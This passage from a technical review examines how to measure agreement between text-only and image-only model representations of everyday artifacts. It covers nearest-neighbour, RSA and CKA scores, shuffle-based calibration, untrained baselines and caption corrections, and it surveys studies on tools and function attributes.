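In both tables, the two nearest neighbours of each tool are the other two tools, and the two nearest neighbours of each vessel are the other two vessels. The mutual 2-nearest-neighbour score is therefore 12/12, or 1.00, compared with a chance level of 2/5.

For RSA, the researcher ranks the 15 pairs of objects in each table. (Ranking similarities instead of distances reverses both orders and gives the same result.) The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 162, so

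RSA = 1 − (6 × 162) / (15 × (15² − 1)) = 0.71

Linear CKA for the same tables is 0.96. All three scores look impressive.

Suppose that people who see only the silhouettes group the three tools together as long and flat, and the three vessels together as wide and rounded. The researcher can remove the effect of this difference in shape by subtracting, from each pair's similarity, the average for pairs of its type. The average for pairs with the same shape is 0.60 in the text table and 0.70 in the image table, and for pairs with different shapes it is 0.20 and 0.30. The similarity of knife and scissors, for example, becomes +0.08 in the text table and −0.04 in the image table. The nearest neighbours are then as follows.

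| Object | Two nearest in text | Two nearest in images | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Bowl, scissors | Saw, bottle | 0 |
| Scissors | Knife, bottle | Cup, bottle | 1 |
| Saw | Knife, bottle | Knife, bottle | 2 |
| Cup | Bottle, knife | Bowl, scissors | 0 |
| Bowl | Knife, cup | Cup, scissors | 1 |
| Bottle | Cup, knife | Knife, saw | 1 |

The mutual 2-nearest-neighbour score falls from 1.00 to 0.42 (5/12), which is almost exactly chance level, and RSA falls from 0.71 to −0.04. All of the models' agreement came from the division between tools and vessels.

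This doesn't prove that the models agreed only about shape. The three tools all cut and the three vessels all hold things, so purpose divides the objects the same way shape does, and subtracting shape also subtracted purpose. No calculation on these six objects can separate the two, which is why the test needs objects like the scalpel and the pizza wheel.

### Choices that change the verdict

Even in this small example, the score depends on the number of neighbours, k. Before the correction for shape, it is 0.50 for k = 1 (chance 0.20), 1.00 for k = 2 (chance 0.40) and 0.78 for k = 3 (chance 0.60). The score is perfect at k = 2 because each group has exactly three members.

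In larger collections, the score depends on k relative to the number of items. Shi and colleagues compared image and language models on growing sets of captioned photographs. With k fixed at 10, the median score fell from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. Each photograph has more close competitors in a larger set, so matching its ten nearest neighbours requires finer distinctions. This at least partly explains why scores fall so sharply in very large collections. When k was the same fraction of the set, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4 percent. A score for 60 tools with k = 10 is therefore not comparable with a score for 1,024 mixed pictures at the same k.

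Measuring agreement also requires choosing which layers to compare, because a network produces a representation at every layer and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match. Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers and kept the highest result. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs, and the best of 768 scores will be above the average chance level even if the models have nothing in common. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, avoided this bias by choosing each language model's layer on 800 photographs and measuring agreement on 3,200 others.

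Even the way the vectors are prepared can reverse a result. Transformers often produce a few extreme values, which Huh and colleagues cut off before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did the same for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, larger models agreed more with image models. The correlation between size and agreement was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the nearest-neighbour score. When they only scaled the vectors to equal length, larger models agreed less, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92.

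A researcher also has to decide whether to use one example of each object or an average over several. Kutlu measured the mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score between an image model and Pythia-6.9B, a text-only language model, on captioned photographs. The score was 0.118 with one caption per photograph and 0.211 with the average of five captions. Averages over many photographs and sentences are more relevant to a claim about knives in general, but they hide whether bread knives and penknives are close together.

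The range of objects may matter most for artifacts. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about broad categories with agreement about individual items. When the pictures come from many categories, agreement about categories dominates. Any competent image classifier separates dogs from cars, so two classifiers can have a high CKA score without agreeing about which dogs look alike.

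The paper supports this with two results from image models. The models with the lowest capacity agreed most closely under CKA, presumably because they had little room to represent anything beyond the categories. When the pictures showed only dog breeds, different types of network disagreed in ways that the broader set of pictures had concealed. These experiments did not include text models, but the same problem should arise when comparing them with image models. A text model and an image model can both separate tools from animals and furniture while disagreeing about whether a saw is more like a knife or a hammer.

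The six objects show the same effect on a small scale, with an RSA of 0.71 for the full set but −0.5 among the tools and +0.5 among the vessels. Each group has only three pairs, so neither score is strong evidence, but their average of zero is consistent with the result after correcting for shape. A study of artifacts should therefore report a score for tools alone as well as one for a mixed collection.

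### Comparing scores with shuffled pairings

A score means little without knowing what unrelated representations would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find this out by shuffling. They keep both sets of vectors but randomly reassign which caption goes with which picture, recalculate the score, and repeat this at least 200 times. They then take the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

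calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, each shuffle has to include the same search.

For the six objects, a researcher can work out all 720 possible shuffles. The 2-nearest-neighbour score is 1.00 in the 72 shuffles that keep the tools together and the vessels together, and 1/3 in the rest, so the average is 2/5. A perfect score occurs by chance one time in ten, so even 1.00 is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

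The chance level is a bigger problem for CKA. Every coordinate of one model has some accidental correlation with every coordinate of the other. CKA squares these correlations, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of dimensions that a model's vectors effectively use. It is 3.1 for the text table and 2.7 for the image table, so the average shuffled CKA is 0.58. The score of 0.96 is less impressive against that baseline than against zero.

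Studies of artifacts are especially vulnerable because they often use few objects. For 60 objects and two unrelated sets of random vectors with 1,000 dimensions each, the formula gives an average CKA of about 0.94. Real models have fewer effective dimensions, so their chance level is lower but can still be far above zero. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score depends only on k and n, and the chance level of RSA stays close to zero.

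Gröger and colleagues applied their method to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia as Huh and colleagues had. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with image models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.85 for the 10-nearest-neighbour score. Calibration lowered the CKA correlation to 0.45 but left the nearest-neighbour correlation almost unchanged at 0.84. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours as the models improve, but that there is little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of items. They also found no agreement beyond chance on the exact distances between close neighbours.

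Nearly all of the apparent global convergence, meaning growth in agreement as models improve, disappeared. Global agreement itself remained, since CKA was still above chance for all 204 pairs. If the conclusion is right, image and text models are more likely to agree on which objects are closest to a knife, such as scissors, than on how far tools are from furniture.

Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about global convergence. They show that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and that level can rise with model size. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared fixed layers instead, preparing the vectors as Huh and colleagues did, the trend kept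 its direction in all four families they tested. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open, but both groups find that the trend in the nearest-neighbour score remains after calibration.

The way a researcher shuffles determines what the test rules out. If there are several photographs of each kind of object, the shuffle should move all photographs of the same kind together, since they are not independent. To test whether two models agree about more than broad categories, a researcher can shuffle tools only among tools and vessels only among vessels. In the six-object example, every such shuffle gives a 2-nearest-neighbour score of 1.00, so the real score provides no evidence of finer agreement. No shuffle removes the effects of shape or of captions on the training data, because those effects create real relationships between matching images and texts.

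### Untrained models as a baseline

Two networks can also agree before they have learned anything, because of how they process their input. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between pairs of untrained models with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 against 0.592.

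Shuffling would not reveal this problem. Both networks receive the same sentences, and even a random network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs, so their agreement disappears when the sentences are no longer correctly paired. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between language models comes from their shared architecture. The size of the gap may depend on the layers, since CKA between trained models was 0.875 in earlier layers and 0.274 in later ones. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would also be a mistake, because trained and untrained models may agree about different things.

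The danger should be smaller when one model receives photographs and the other receives words, and Shang and colleagues found almost no similarity between untrained networks in their comparison. But some danger remains, because an untrained image network can still separate long objects from round ones, and an untrained text network can give similar vectors to captions that share words, including "long" and "round". Running the same test on untrained versions of both models takes little compute and shows how much of the score arises without learning.

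### Correcting for incomplete captions

Chance and architecture can make agreement look too high, while incomplete captions make it look too low. One person describes a photograph as "a man slicing bread" and another as "a kitchen with blue tiles". A language model's vector for either caption reflects the scene but also what that particular writer chose to mention. Kutlu separates the two by using several captions of the same scene:

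CKA = CKA* × A_image × A_text

CKA* is the agreement that would remain if the researcher could average over unlimited captions and views of each scene. The two A terms are reliability factors between 0 and 1, and for an average of r captions

A_text = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖

Each caption's vector has a part shared by all captions of the same scene and a part specific to that caption. B is the covariance of the shared part (a table of how its coordinates vary together), and W is the covariance of the specific part. Two captions per scene are enough to estimate both. If the captions of each scene all had the same vector, W would be zero and A_text would be 1.

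The correction can change which model scores highest. Kutlu compared language models with DINOv2 on 5,000 video clips. With single captions, MiniLM, a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters, scored 0.268 and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.171. After correction, MiniLM scored 0.516 and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546. MiniLM had led because its vectors depend less on a caption's wording, not because it arranged the scenes more like DINOv2 does.

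Kutlu checked the method by using two captions per clip to predict the score for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions. The predictions were off by at most 0.004 on average. An earlier test on photographs missed the accuracy target Kutlu had set in advance, probably because the prediction was based on one set of photographs and checked on another.

The correction is unreliable when a model's representations of different captions of the same scene have almost nothing in common. In one early layer of a small Pythia model, it raised CKA from 0.004 to 0.919, and Kutlu warns against interpreting such values. It also can't restore what every caption leaves out. If no caption of a corkscrew mentions wine, the corrected score is computed as if that omission were part of the scene.

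For artifacts, the same approach would need at least two photographs and two sentences for each kind of object. The researcher could then estimate how much of the disagreement about corkscrews comes from the particular photographs and sentences.

### The same-modality ceiling

Even a calibrated and corrected score of, say, 0.3 between an image model and a text model is hard to interpret alone, because two good image models don't agree perfectly with each other either. Their agreement is the same-modality ceiling. A 0.3 is a strong result if two image models score 0.35 on the same set of tools, but a weak one if they score 0.9.

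The ceiling depends heavily on which models set it. On photographs, Kutlu found a CKA of 0.679 between DINOv2 and an image classifier, but only about 0.12 between DINOv2 and masked autoencoders. A researcher could make the same cross-modal score look excellent or poor by choosing the reference models afterwards, so it is better to name them in advance and report several.

The two models that set the ceiling should also receive different examples. When Kutlu gave pairs of language models the same caption, their median CKA was 0.574, but with different captions of the same photograph it was 0.193. Much of the higher figure reflects details of the caption that an image model never receives. For tools, the two image models should therefore receive images of different knives. "Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because two image models that learned in very different ways could agree less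 than a text model and an image model do.

### A checklist for reported scores

- **Chance level:** What is the average score for shuffled pairings, and did the shuffles repeat any search over layers?
- **Scale:** How many objects are there, and what fraction of them is k?
- **Range of objects:** Does the agreement hold among tools alone, or only in a collection that also includes animals and vehicles?
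- **Shape:** Does it hold for objects whose purpose can't be guessed from their outline?
- **Layers and preparation:** Did the researchers make these choices on separate objects, and does the result survive other reasonable choices?
- **Untrained models:** What do the same networks score with random weights?
- **Examples per object:** Is the score for single photographs and sentences or for averages, and how reliable is each?
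- **Ceiling:** How well do two models of the same modality agree on the same kinds of object when they receive different examples?
- **Recoverability:** Can a probe identify the purpose of new objects from each model separately?

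## What tests across all kinds of content have found

Most comparisons of image and text models use photographs of many kinds of things, only some of which are tools. In these comparisons, the models agree well above chance about broad kinds of content, but much less about finer distinctions. Because a text model and an image model will agree to some extent about almost any mixed set of pictures, scores for knives and chairs need to be compared with that general level of agreement.

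### The early evidence

Huh and colleagues compared image and language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text. It reached about 0.16, which means that two models shared about 1.6 of each picture's 10 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Better image models also agreed more closely with language models.

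A comparison of 78 image models on photographs of places found that models that did well on more visual tasks agreed closely with one another, while weak models varied more. This fits the idea that models converge as they become more capable, although capable models also tend to share more training data.

Li and colleagues tested whether an image model's vector for a category could be used to find the category's name. They averaged the image model's vectors over many pictures of each category, and a language model's vectors over many Wikipedia sentences containing the category's name. They then fitted a rotation from image vectors to word vectors on 70 percent of the categories and applied it to the rest. With the best pair of models, the correct word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates, for 64.1 percent of the held-out categories. Chance would give about 0.15 percent. Larger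 language models did better, with no sign of levelling off.

Only about one category in 20 landed on exactly the right word. Li and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 100 words as roughly a coarse class of meanings. A vector for corkscrews that landed among the words for kitchen utensils could therefore count as a success even if the image model had no information about wine or corks. The 64 percent is strong evidence that the models agree about broad classes, but weak evidence that they agree about particular tools.

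Everyday artifacts may also be harder than average. For the same pair of models, success fell from 57 percent for names with one meaning to 25 percent for names with four or more, and from 64 percent for rare names to 25 percent for the 10,000 most common. "Chair", for example, is a common word that can also mean the head of a committee. Success was also lower for categories whose pictures varied a lot (58 percent) than for the most uniform ones (71 percent).

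The method also needs some correct pairs to start from. With as few as 297, it did far better than chance, so the two arrangements are similar enough to link using a small set of known pairs. But every algorithm that Li and colleagues tried without any pairs failed.

### Larger collections

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked whether Huh and colleagues' result depended on using so few pictures. They kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched much larger pools for each one's neighbours. They used DINOv2 as the image model and OpenLLaMA-3B as the language model.

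| Pool searched for neighbours | Score for k = 10 | Score for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pictures | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million web pictures | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With the large pool, the models shared only about one neighbour for every 12 pictures. Most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large pools were near-copies of the query that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

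They explain the fall using a car. In a small pool, both models may choose the same neighbour because it is the only other car. In a pool of millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. Similarly, an image model might pair a bread knife with another knife lying at the same angle, while a language model might pair it with a knife from the same manufacturer.

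Agreement between two models of the same modality held up much better as the pool grew. For k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every pool size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. So larger pools don't destroy agreement by themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because both language models read the same captions, and Kutlu found that this raises their agreement.

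Poor captions don't explain the fall either. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write descriptions of around 500 words for a million of the pictures. With these descriptions, the scores were higher at every pool size but still fell as the pool grew.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that at least part of the fall comes from keeping k fixed while the pool grows. Koepke and colleagues' own score stayed stable when k was always 1 percent of the pool, about the same share as 10 neighbours out of 1,024 pictures.

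But the size of the collection doesn't explain why scores fall faster for some pairs of models than for others. When Shi and colleagues measured this on a separate set of photographs, a tenfold larger collection cut the typical score for an image model and a language model to about 27 percent of its previous value. The score for two image models fell to about 62 percent, and the score for two copies of one language model trained from different random starting values barely changed. A score due to chance alone would fall to 10 percent. So image and text models differ more from each other in their fine distinctions than two image models do.

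The remaining disagreement is mostly about what convergence means. Shi and colleagues treat agreement at each scale as a separate question. Koepke and colleagues argue that models with the same representation would agree at every scale, so a lack of agreement at a fine scale counts against the platonic representation hypothesis. Redundant encoding doesn't require agreement at a fine scale.

THINGS contains 1,854 kinds of object, and one percent of them is about 19. The stable score therefore roughly measures how many of the 19 kinds of object nearest to a knife are the same in two models. Even at that level of detail, the overlap for single Wikipedia pictures with short captions was only about one in seven.

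### Classes and individual photographs

Koepke and colleagues also used ImageNet, whose class labels let them separate agreement about classes from agreement about individual photographs. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, which read Gemini's description of each photograph. The table shows how close this agreement came to the agreement between two image models. The last row is calculated from the researchers' scores of 0.79 for image and text models and 0.94 for the image models that agreed least.

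| What the score compares | Share of the agreement between image models |
|---|---|
| Overall structure, using CKA | 83–92% |
| Order of distances among all photographs, using RSA | 51–58% |
| Order of distances among photographs of one class, using RSA | 77–85% |
| Order of distances among class averages, using RSA | About 84% |

The last row is the most relevant to claims about categories. When each class is represented by the average of its photographs, image and text models order the classes similarly, though they agree less than two image models do. Agreement is much lower when the comparison uses individual photographs across all classes.

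Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. The result for photographs within one class fits this conclusion less well, because 77–85 percent is close to the figure for class averages. It suggests that the models also agree to some extent about which photographs of corkscrews, for example, are alike. However, Gemini wrote the descriptions from the photographs, so a long description can include details such as a red handle or a dark background. This kind of agreement is therefore weak evidence of what a language model has learned about corkscrews from ordinary text.

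The ceiling here also depends on which image models are compared. Two models from the same family had an RSA of about 0.95 with each other, while DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are still closely related, had about 0.82.

Koepke and colleagues also found that an image model and a text model matched more closely when each model's vectors were reduced to the few directions along which they varied most. With only three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55, whereas the RSA between two models of the same modality fell by at most 0.02. The other directions can't be mere noise, because they match between models of the same modality. CKA hardly changed, since the top three directions supplied 80 percent of its weight, which helps explain why CKA shows more agreement than RSA.

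Three directions might be enough to separate a few broad groups, such as animals, buildings and household objects, but are unlikely to separate cutting tools from fastening tools. Nobody has shown whether image and text models represent an artifact's purpose in the part they share or in the part they organise differently.

### Better captions and better language models

Caption quality affects both the level of agreement and how it changes as language models improve. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the typical RSA between DINOv2 and language models rose from 0.48 with Gemini's shortest captions to 0.64 with longer ones, and stopped rising at about 250 words. The original captions were poor enough to reduce agreement even between language models. Two models from different families scored 0.75 on them, but at least 0.92 on any of Gemini's captions.

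Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models to see whether newer ones continued the trend that Huh and colleagues had found, in which more capable models agreed more with DINOv2. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models scored higher than the older ones, but they agreed with DINOv2 less than the trend predicted for those scores. On tests closer to predicting the next word, the trend partly continued.

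Those comparisons used the original Wikipedia captions. In November 2026, Herbst, Akata and colleagues repeated the comparison on several sets of pictures in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, using 21 language models and DINOv3. They measured the correlation, across the language models, between agreement with DINOv3 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Pictures and captions | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and agreement |
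|---|---|
| CC3M, short machine-written captions | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy captions | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, detailed captions written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to about 10 percent of their length | 0.59 |

The trend was clearest with the detailed captions and nearly as strong when a language model had summarised them to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and informative about the picture. This is plausible, but only the last two rows compare captions for the same photographs.

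The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models lie on a line fitted to older ones, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether more capable models agree more across the whole group. Their findings can both be true if agreement keeps rising but more slowly. Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns coarse agreement. When Koepke and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among a million pictures, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared.

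On DOCCI, language models' agreement with image models correlated with their scores on a test of science questions (0.73), but not significantly with their scores on mathematical word problems. Knowing what things are like is more relevant to matching an image model than arithmetic is, so for artifacts, a test of everyday physical knowledge would be a better measure of a language model than its general score.

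Herbst and colleagues also provide reference points for interpreting a score. On two datasets with good captions, pairs of separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3, while pairs of models of the same modality scored about 0.5. The separately trained image and text pairs also scored higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together, so CLIP's score is not an upper limit. The text models in these pairs were large and specialised in representing passages of text, which may explain part of the difference.

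The agreement was strongest in the later layers, though never in the last one. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions, out of the thousands in a language model's vectors, were enough to preserve most of the agreement, but much stronger compression destroyed it. This is compatible with the three directions in the ImageNet experiment, because a few directions can put distances between broad groups in the right order, while identifying an item's ten nearest neighbours takes more detail.

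### Editing pictures and averaging examples

The scores so far don't show which features of a picture the agreement depends on. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) edited 1,000 photographs and their captions to find out. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, then measured how well it predicted the vectors for new photographs.

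Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not reduce agreement in the main experiment. In three other families of language models, removing colour reduced it slightly, perhaps because captions often mention colours. Removing the background reduced agreement, and removing the objects while keeping the background reduced it more. Changing the captions also reduced agreement. Scrambling their word order reduced it most when the researchers predicted text vectors from image vectors.

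He and colleagues conclude that the agreement depends on meaning and not on appearance, which goes too far for artifacts. A grey, slightly tilted knife keeps its outline, so neither edit tests whether the models agree only about shape. Comparing the scalpel and the pizza wheel would test this. The background result also shows that part of the agreement depends on the setting.

In another experiment, people had chosen the better of two pictures generated from the same prompt. For every pair of models, the preferred pictures agreed better with the prompt. He and colleagues take this as evidence of fine agreement. But people may prefer a picture because it shows everything the prompt mentions, and a model could detect a missing object without making fine distinctions between similar ones. The models could therefore still agree only weakly about close neighbours.

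Averaging over examples gave a clearer benefit. Agreement rose as He and colleagues averaged a language model's vectors over more captions of the same photograph, up to about ten captions. Averaging an image model's vectors over several pictures for one caption also helped, up to about seven pictures. Averaging made no difference when they shuffled the captions among the photographs, so the gain comes from content that matching pictures and captions share.

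This fits Kutlu's results with several captions per photograph. It also helps explain why Li and colleagues found strong agreement when they averaged over many pictures and sentences for each category, while single photographs in a large pool show so little. The low scores for single photographs are therefore weaker evidence against claims about categories than they first appear.

There are two reasons for caution. He and colleagues averaged over descriptions of one scene, not over many different knives. They also generated the extra pictures from captions with Stable Diffusion, and these pictures may be more typical and more closely tied to the words than real photographs would be.

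### Carrying word directions into image classifiers

These studies all compare how models represent the same items. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether part of a language model's representation also works inside an image model. For each word, they calculated the direction in a language model's hidden layer that most increases the chance of the model producing that word. They did the same for each of the 1,000 numbered ImageNet classes in image classifiers, which had learned to assign photographs to these classes without seeing any text.

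They fitted a rotation from word directions to class directions, using just under 600 class names, and tested it on 120 other classes that had no close relatives among those used for fitting. For each test class, they rotated the direction for its name into the classifier and added it to the classifier's internal representation of a photograph. On average, this multiplied the odds of the target class against the others by about 20. A rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. The transfer worked on average for all 437 pairs of models, and it also worked in the other direction, from classifier to language model.

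Measured on a logarithmic scale, the effect was about 23 percent of what the classifier's own direction achieved. It was also mostly coarse, because two-thirds of the increase went equally to the target's siblings, the classes that share its parent category in WordNet. The target gained more than any of its siblings in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent by chance. If the target were a corkscrew, most of the transferred information might amount to "a kind of hand tool".

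There is some evidence that image and text models agree on distinctions finer than broad categories. Across 161 class names, the word and class directions had a nearest-neighbour score of 0.245, corrected so that chance is 0. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled names only within each category, the score was no more than about 0.07, so category membership alone isn't enough to produce the agreement.

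Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation can map all the directions in one model onto those in the other if and only if both models respond alike when pushed along them. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and by the same proportion in both models. They also show that normalisation layers, which rescale a network's vectors to a standard size, fix the angles between directions within each model. This makes the angles meaningful to compare, but it doesn't explain why they should be similar in two models. They conjecture that both models recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, but leave testing this to future work.

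For the image classifiers, human categories are a more immediate explanation. The classifiers were not trained on the word "corkscrew", but their numbered classes correspond to WordNet nouns, so training required them to form a direction for corkscrews.

Murphy and Brostow added a simple ImageNet classifier to 14 versions of the self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3, without changing the models. The resulting class directions agreed less with language models than did those from the same networks with randomly reset layers (0.140 against 0.174). So directions seem to transfer only when a model has been trained throughout to produce human categories, or at least some other meaningful output.

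However, the ordinary representations of these self-supervised models did agree with those of language models, scoring 0.215, close to the 0.227 for classifiers trained on labels. This is better evidence for redundant encoding than the transfer experiment, because it suggests that image models trained without labels can arrange classes somewhat as language models do. Nouns still influenced which photographs DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on, so the result doesn't rule out crosstalk.

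The same method works on video, which is closer to a record of how people use things. Eight video classifiers agreed with five text-only language models on 40 human actions more than they did when the action names were shuffled. Again, the classifiers had learned from action categories that people defined. Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions for handling objects, such as pushing something from left to right, but only between video models. Comparing those directions with a language model's directions for verbs such as "cut" and "pour" would be a more direct test of whether text and video models agree about how people use objects.

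Murphy and Brostow do not report separate results for artifacts and animals. The average over 120 classes could therefore combine strong transfer for animals, whose classes follow biological descent, with weak transfer for tools.

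## What has been found for tools and other artifacts

No published study appears to have compared text-only and image-only models on tools chosen to separate purpose from shape. The general comparisons mix tools with animals, food and scenery, and He and colleagues leave the question of how agreement varies with the type of content to future work. The closest evidence comes from probes for particular properties of objects, experiments on tools that don't keep text and images apart, and studies of people who have never seen the tools they use.

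### Recovering function from one channel

Oneata and colleagues come closest to testing redundant encoding. They used all 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS and 278 attributes from the McRae norms, including 55 about function, such as "used for cutting" and "used for transportation". For each attribute, they trained linear probes on 17 encoders, one of them untrained. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the objects and tested it on the rest.

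Their score is based on F1, which combines the share of objects with the attribute that a probe identifies (recall) and the share of its identifications that are correct (precision). They subtract the F1 expected from guessing by the attribute's frequency, then average over attributes.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SigLIP | Nothing | 15.4 |
| MAE | Pictures | 35.6 |
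| GloVe | Text (one fixed vector per word) | 39.1 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 44.5 |
| DeBERTa | Text | 45.5 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures, probably with category labels | 47.0 |
| CLIP (image half) | Pictures with captions | 48.4 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP (image half) | Pictures with captions | 50.1 |

On average, the DINOv2 probes found 54 percent of the objects with a given attribute, and 60 percent of their picks were correct. The figures for Gemma were 57 and 69 percent.

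Oneata and colleagues found that image-only encoders were comparable to language models on function attributes too. One might expect language models to do much better, since people often write about what a tool is for, and a photograph of a corkscrew in a drawer shows little about its use. The plots include "used for cutting", but the paper prints no score for it, so the published result concerns function attributes as a group.

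Gemma's lead over DINOv2 depends partly on how the researchers extracted its vectors. Its score ranged from 18.8 to 49.8 across extraction methods, a wider range than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring trained encoders. The highest Gemma score came from taking the vectors for the last piece of the word and averaging them across several layers. A simpler method, averaging the vectors for all pieces of the word in the last layer, gave 44.9. That is almost the same as the score for DINOv2, whose vectors also came from the last layer.

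The sentences that GPT-4o wrote for Gemma could have stated what each object is for. Oneata and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o for sentences that avoided the phrases describing each object's attributes. Gemma scored 43.8 on these and 44.4 on the same number of unrestricted sentences, so explicit statements of function contributed little. But the instruction ruled out only particular phrases, and a sentence about slicing bread could still have helped identify a knife as a cutting tool.

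### Labels and writing in the image models' training

Swin-V2 has the highest score of the models that Oneata and colleagues class as image-only. The evidence suggests that it had to tell concepts apart, although they describe it as self-supervised and stress that its result is surprising for a model that never had to do this.

The version Oneata and colleagues name in their appendix is the "large" Swin-V2, trained on ImageNet-22k, and it seems to have learned by image classification. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the family and used self-supervised training for its two biggest sizes, "huge" and "giant". According to a caption in that paper, the sizes other than "huge" in one comparison learned by image classification, and the training recipe for the large model includes no self-supervised stage. Oneata and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 87.7 percent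 for Swin-V2, the same figure Liu and colleagues report for their large model. The Hugging Face download page for this version, *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, is tagged "Image Classification", which is consistent with that training but may only describe what people use the model for.

Swin-V2 therefore probably learned to sort pictures into about 22,000 noun categories, which makes it a poor example of learning without language. Its probable use of labels also undermines another conclusion in the paper, that labels seem to harm the learning of human-like attributes. That conclusion rested largely on Swin-V2 doing better than Max ViT, a classifier trained on the same pictures, but both models were probably trained with labels.

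The case for image-only learning then depends on DINOv2. It scores 44.5, still well above GloVe's 39.1 and close to DeBERTa's 45.5, so the main finding still holds, but in a weaker form. MAE, at 35.6, is clearly worse than every language model, though it was trained on far fewer images than DINOv2. Nouns influenced which photographs both models were trained on, and the probes can't show how much that matters.

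An image model can also learn language from writing in its photographs. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) placed 1,481 written words on photographic backgrounds and compared each with a control that had scrambled texture in place of the letters. In the largest DINOv3 model, 60 percent of country names had their capital among the ten words with the most similar vectors. Brand names from the same industry also grouped together, and the vectors for written words resembled those for pictures of the things the words name.

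DINOv3 is otherwise well suited to a test on artifacts, because nouns had less influence on which pictures it was trained on. But this result shows that it learned some language in another way. A large DINOv3 model could associate a corkscrew with wine because it has learned to recognize words on packaging.

The older models in the comparison of attributes hardly have this problem. Gjølbye and colleagues tested DINOv2 and MAE at the same sizes. With DINOv2, the capital was among the ten nearest words for one country in 60, and with MAE it was for none. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tests whether a classifier can transfer between pictured objects and their written names, and also finds near-baseline results for DINO and MAE models. These results make it unlikely that DINOv2's score on function comes from reading.

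### Easy attributes and broad classes

A probe trained to detect an attribute may instead learn something else that the examples have in common. Nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, for instance, so a probe that detects food will do well on taste. "Used for transportation" is similarly close to "vehicle".

Oneata and colleagues measured this by checking how far the objects with each attribute fall within a single broad class. Probes did better on attributes that coincide with a class. The correlation was 0.55 for DINOv2 and 0.54 for Gemma, which means that this one factor accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in scores between attributes. (It was 0.34 for the untrained encoder.)

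However, broad classes probably can't explain success on "used for cutting". Online workers classified 51 objects in THINGS as tools and 27 as kitchen tools. Suppose the two groups don't overlap and 20 of these 78 objects are for cutting. A probe that has only the information that an object is some kind of tool would then estimate the chance that it is for cutting at about 26 percent. A standard probe labels an object as a cutting tool only when its estimate is above 50 percent, so it would find none. To find them, it needs finer information, which might be the object's purpose or might be a thin metal edge.

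The held-out objects may also closely resemble objects in the training set. A probe trained on a kitchen knife and a dagger needs little information about cutting to recognise a pocket knife. A much harder test would split the data by shape, with long blades used for training and round ones held out.

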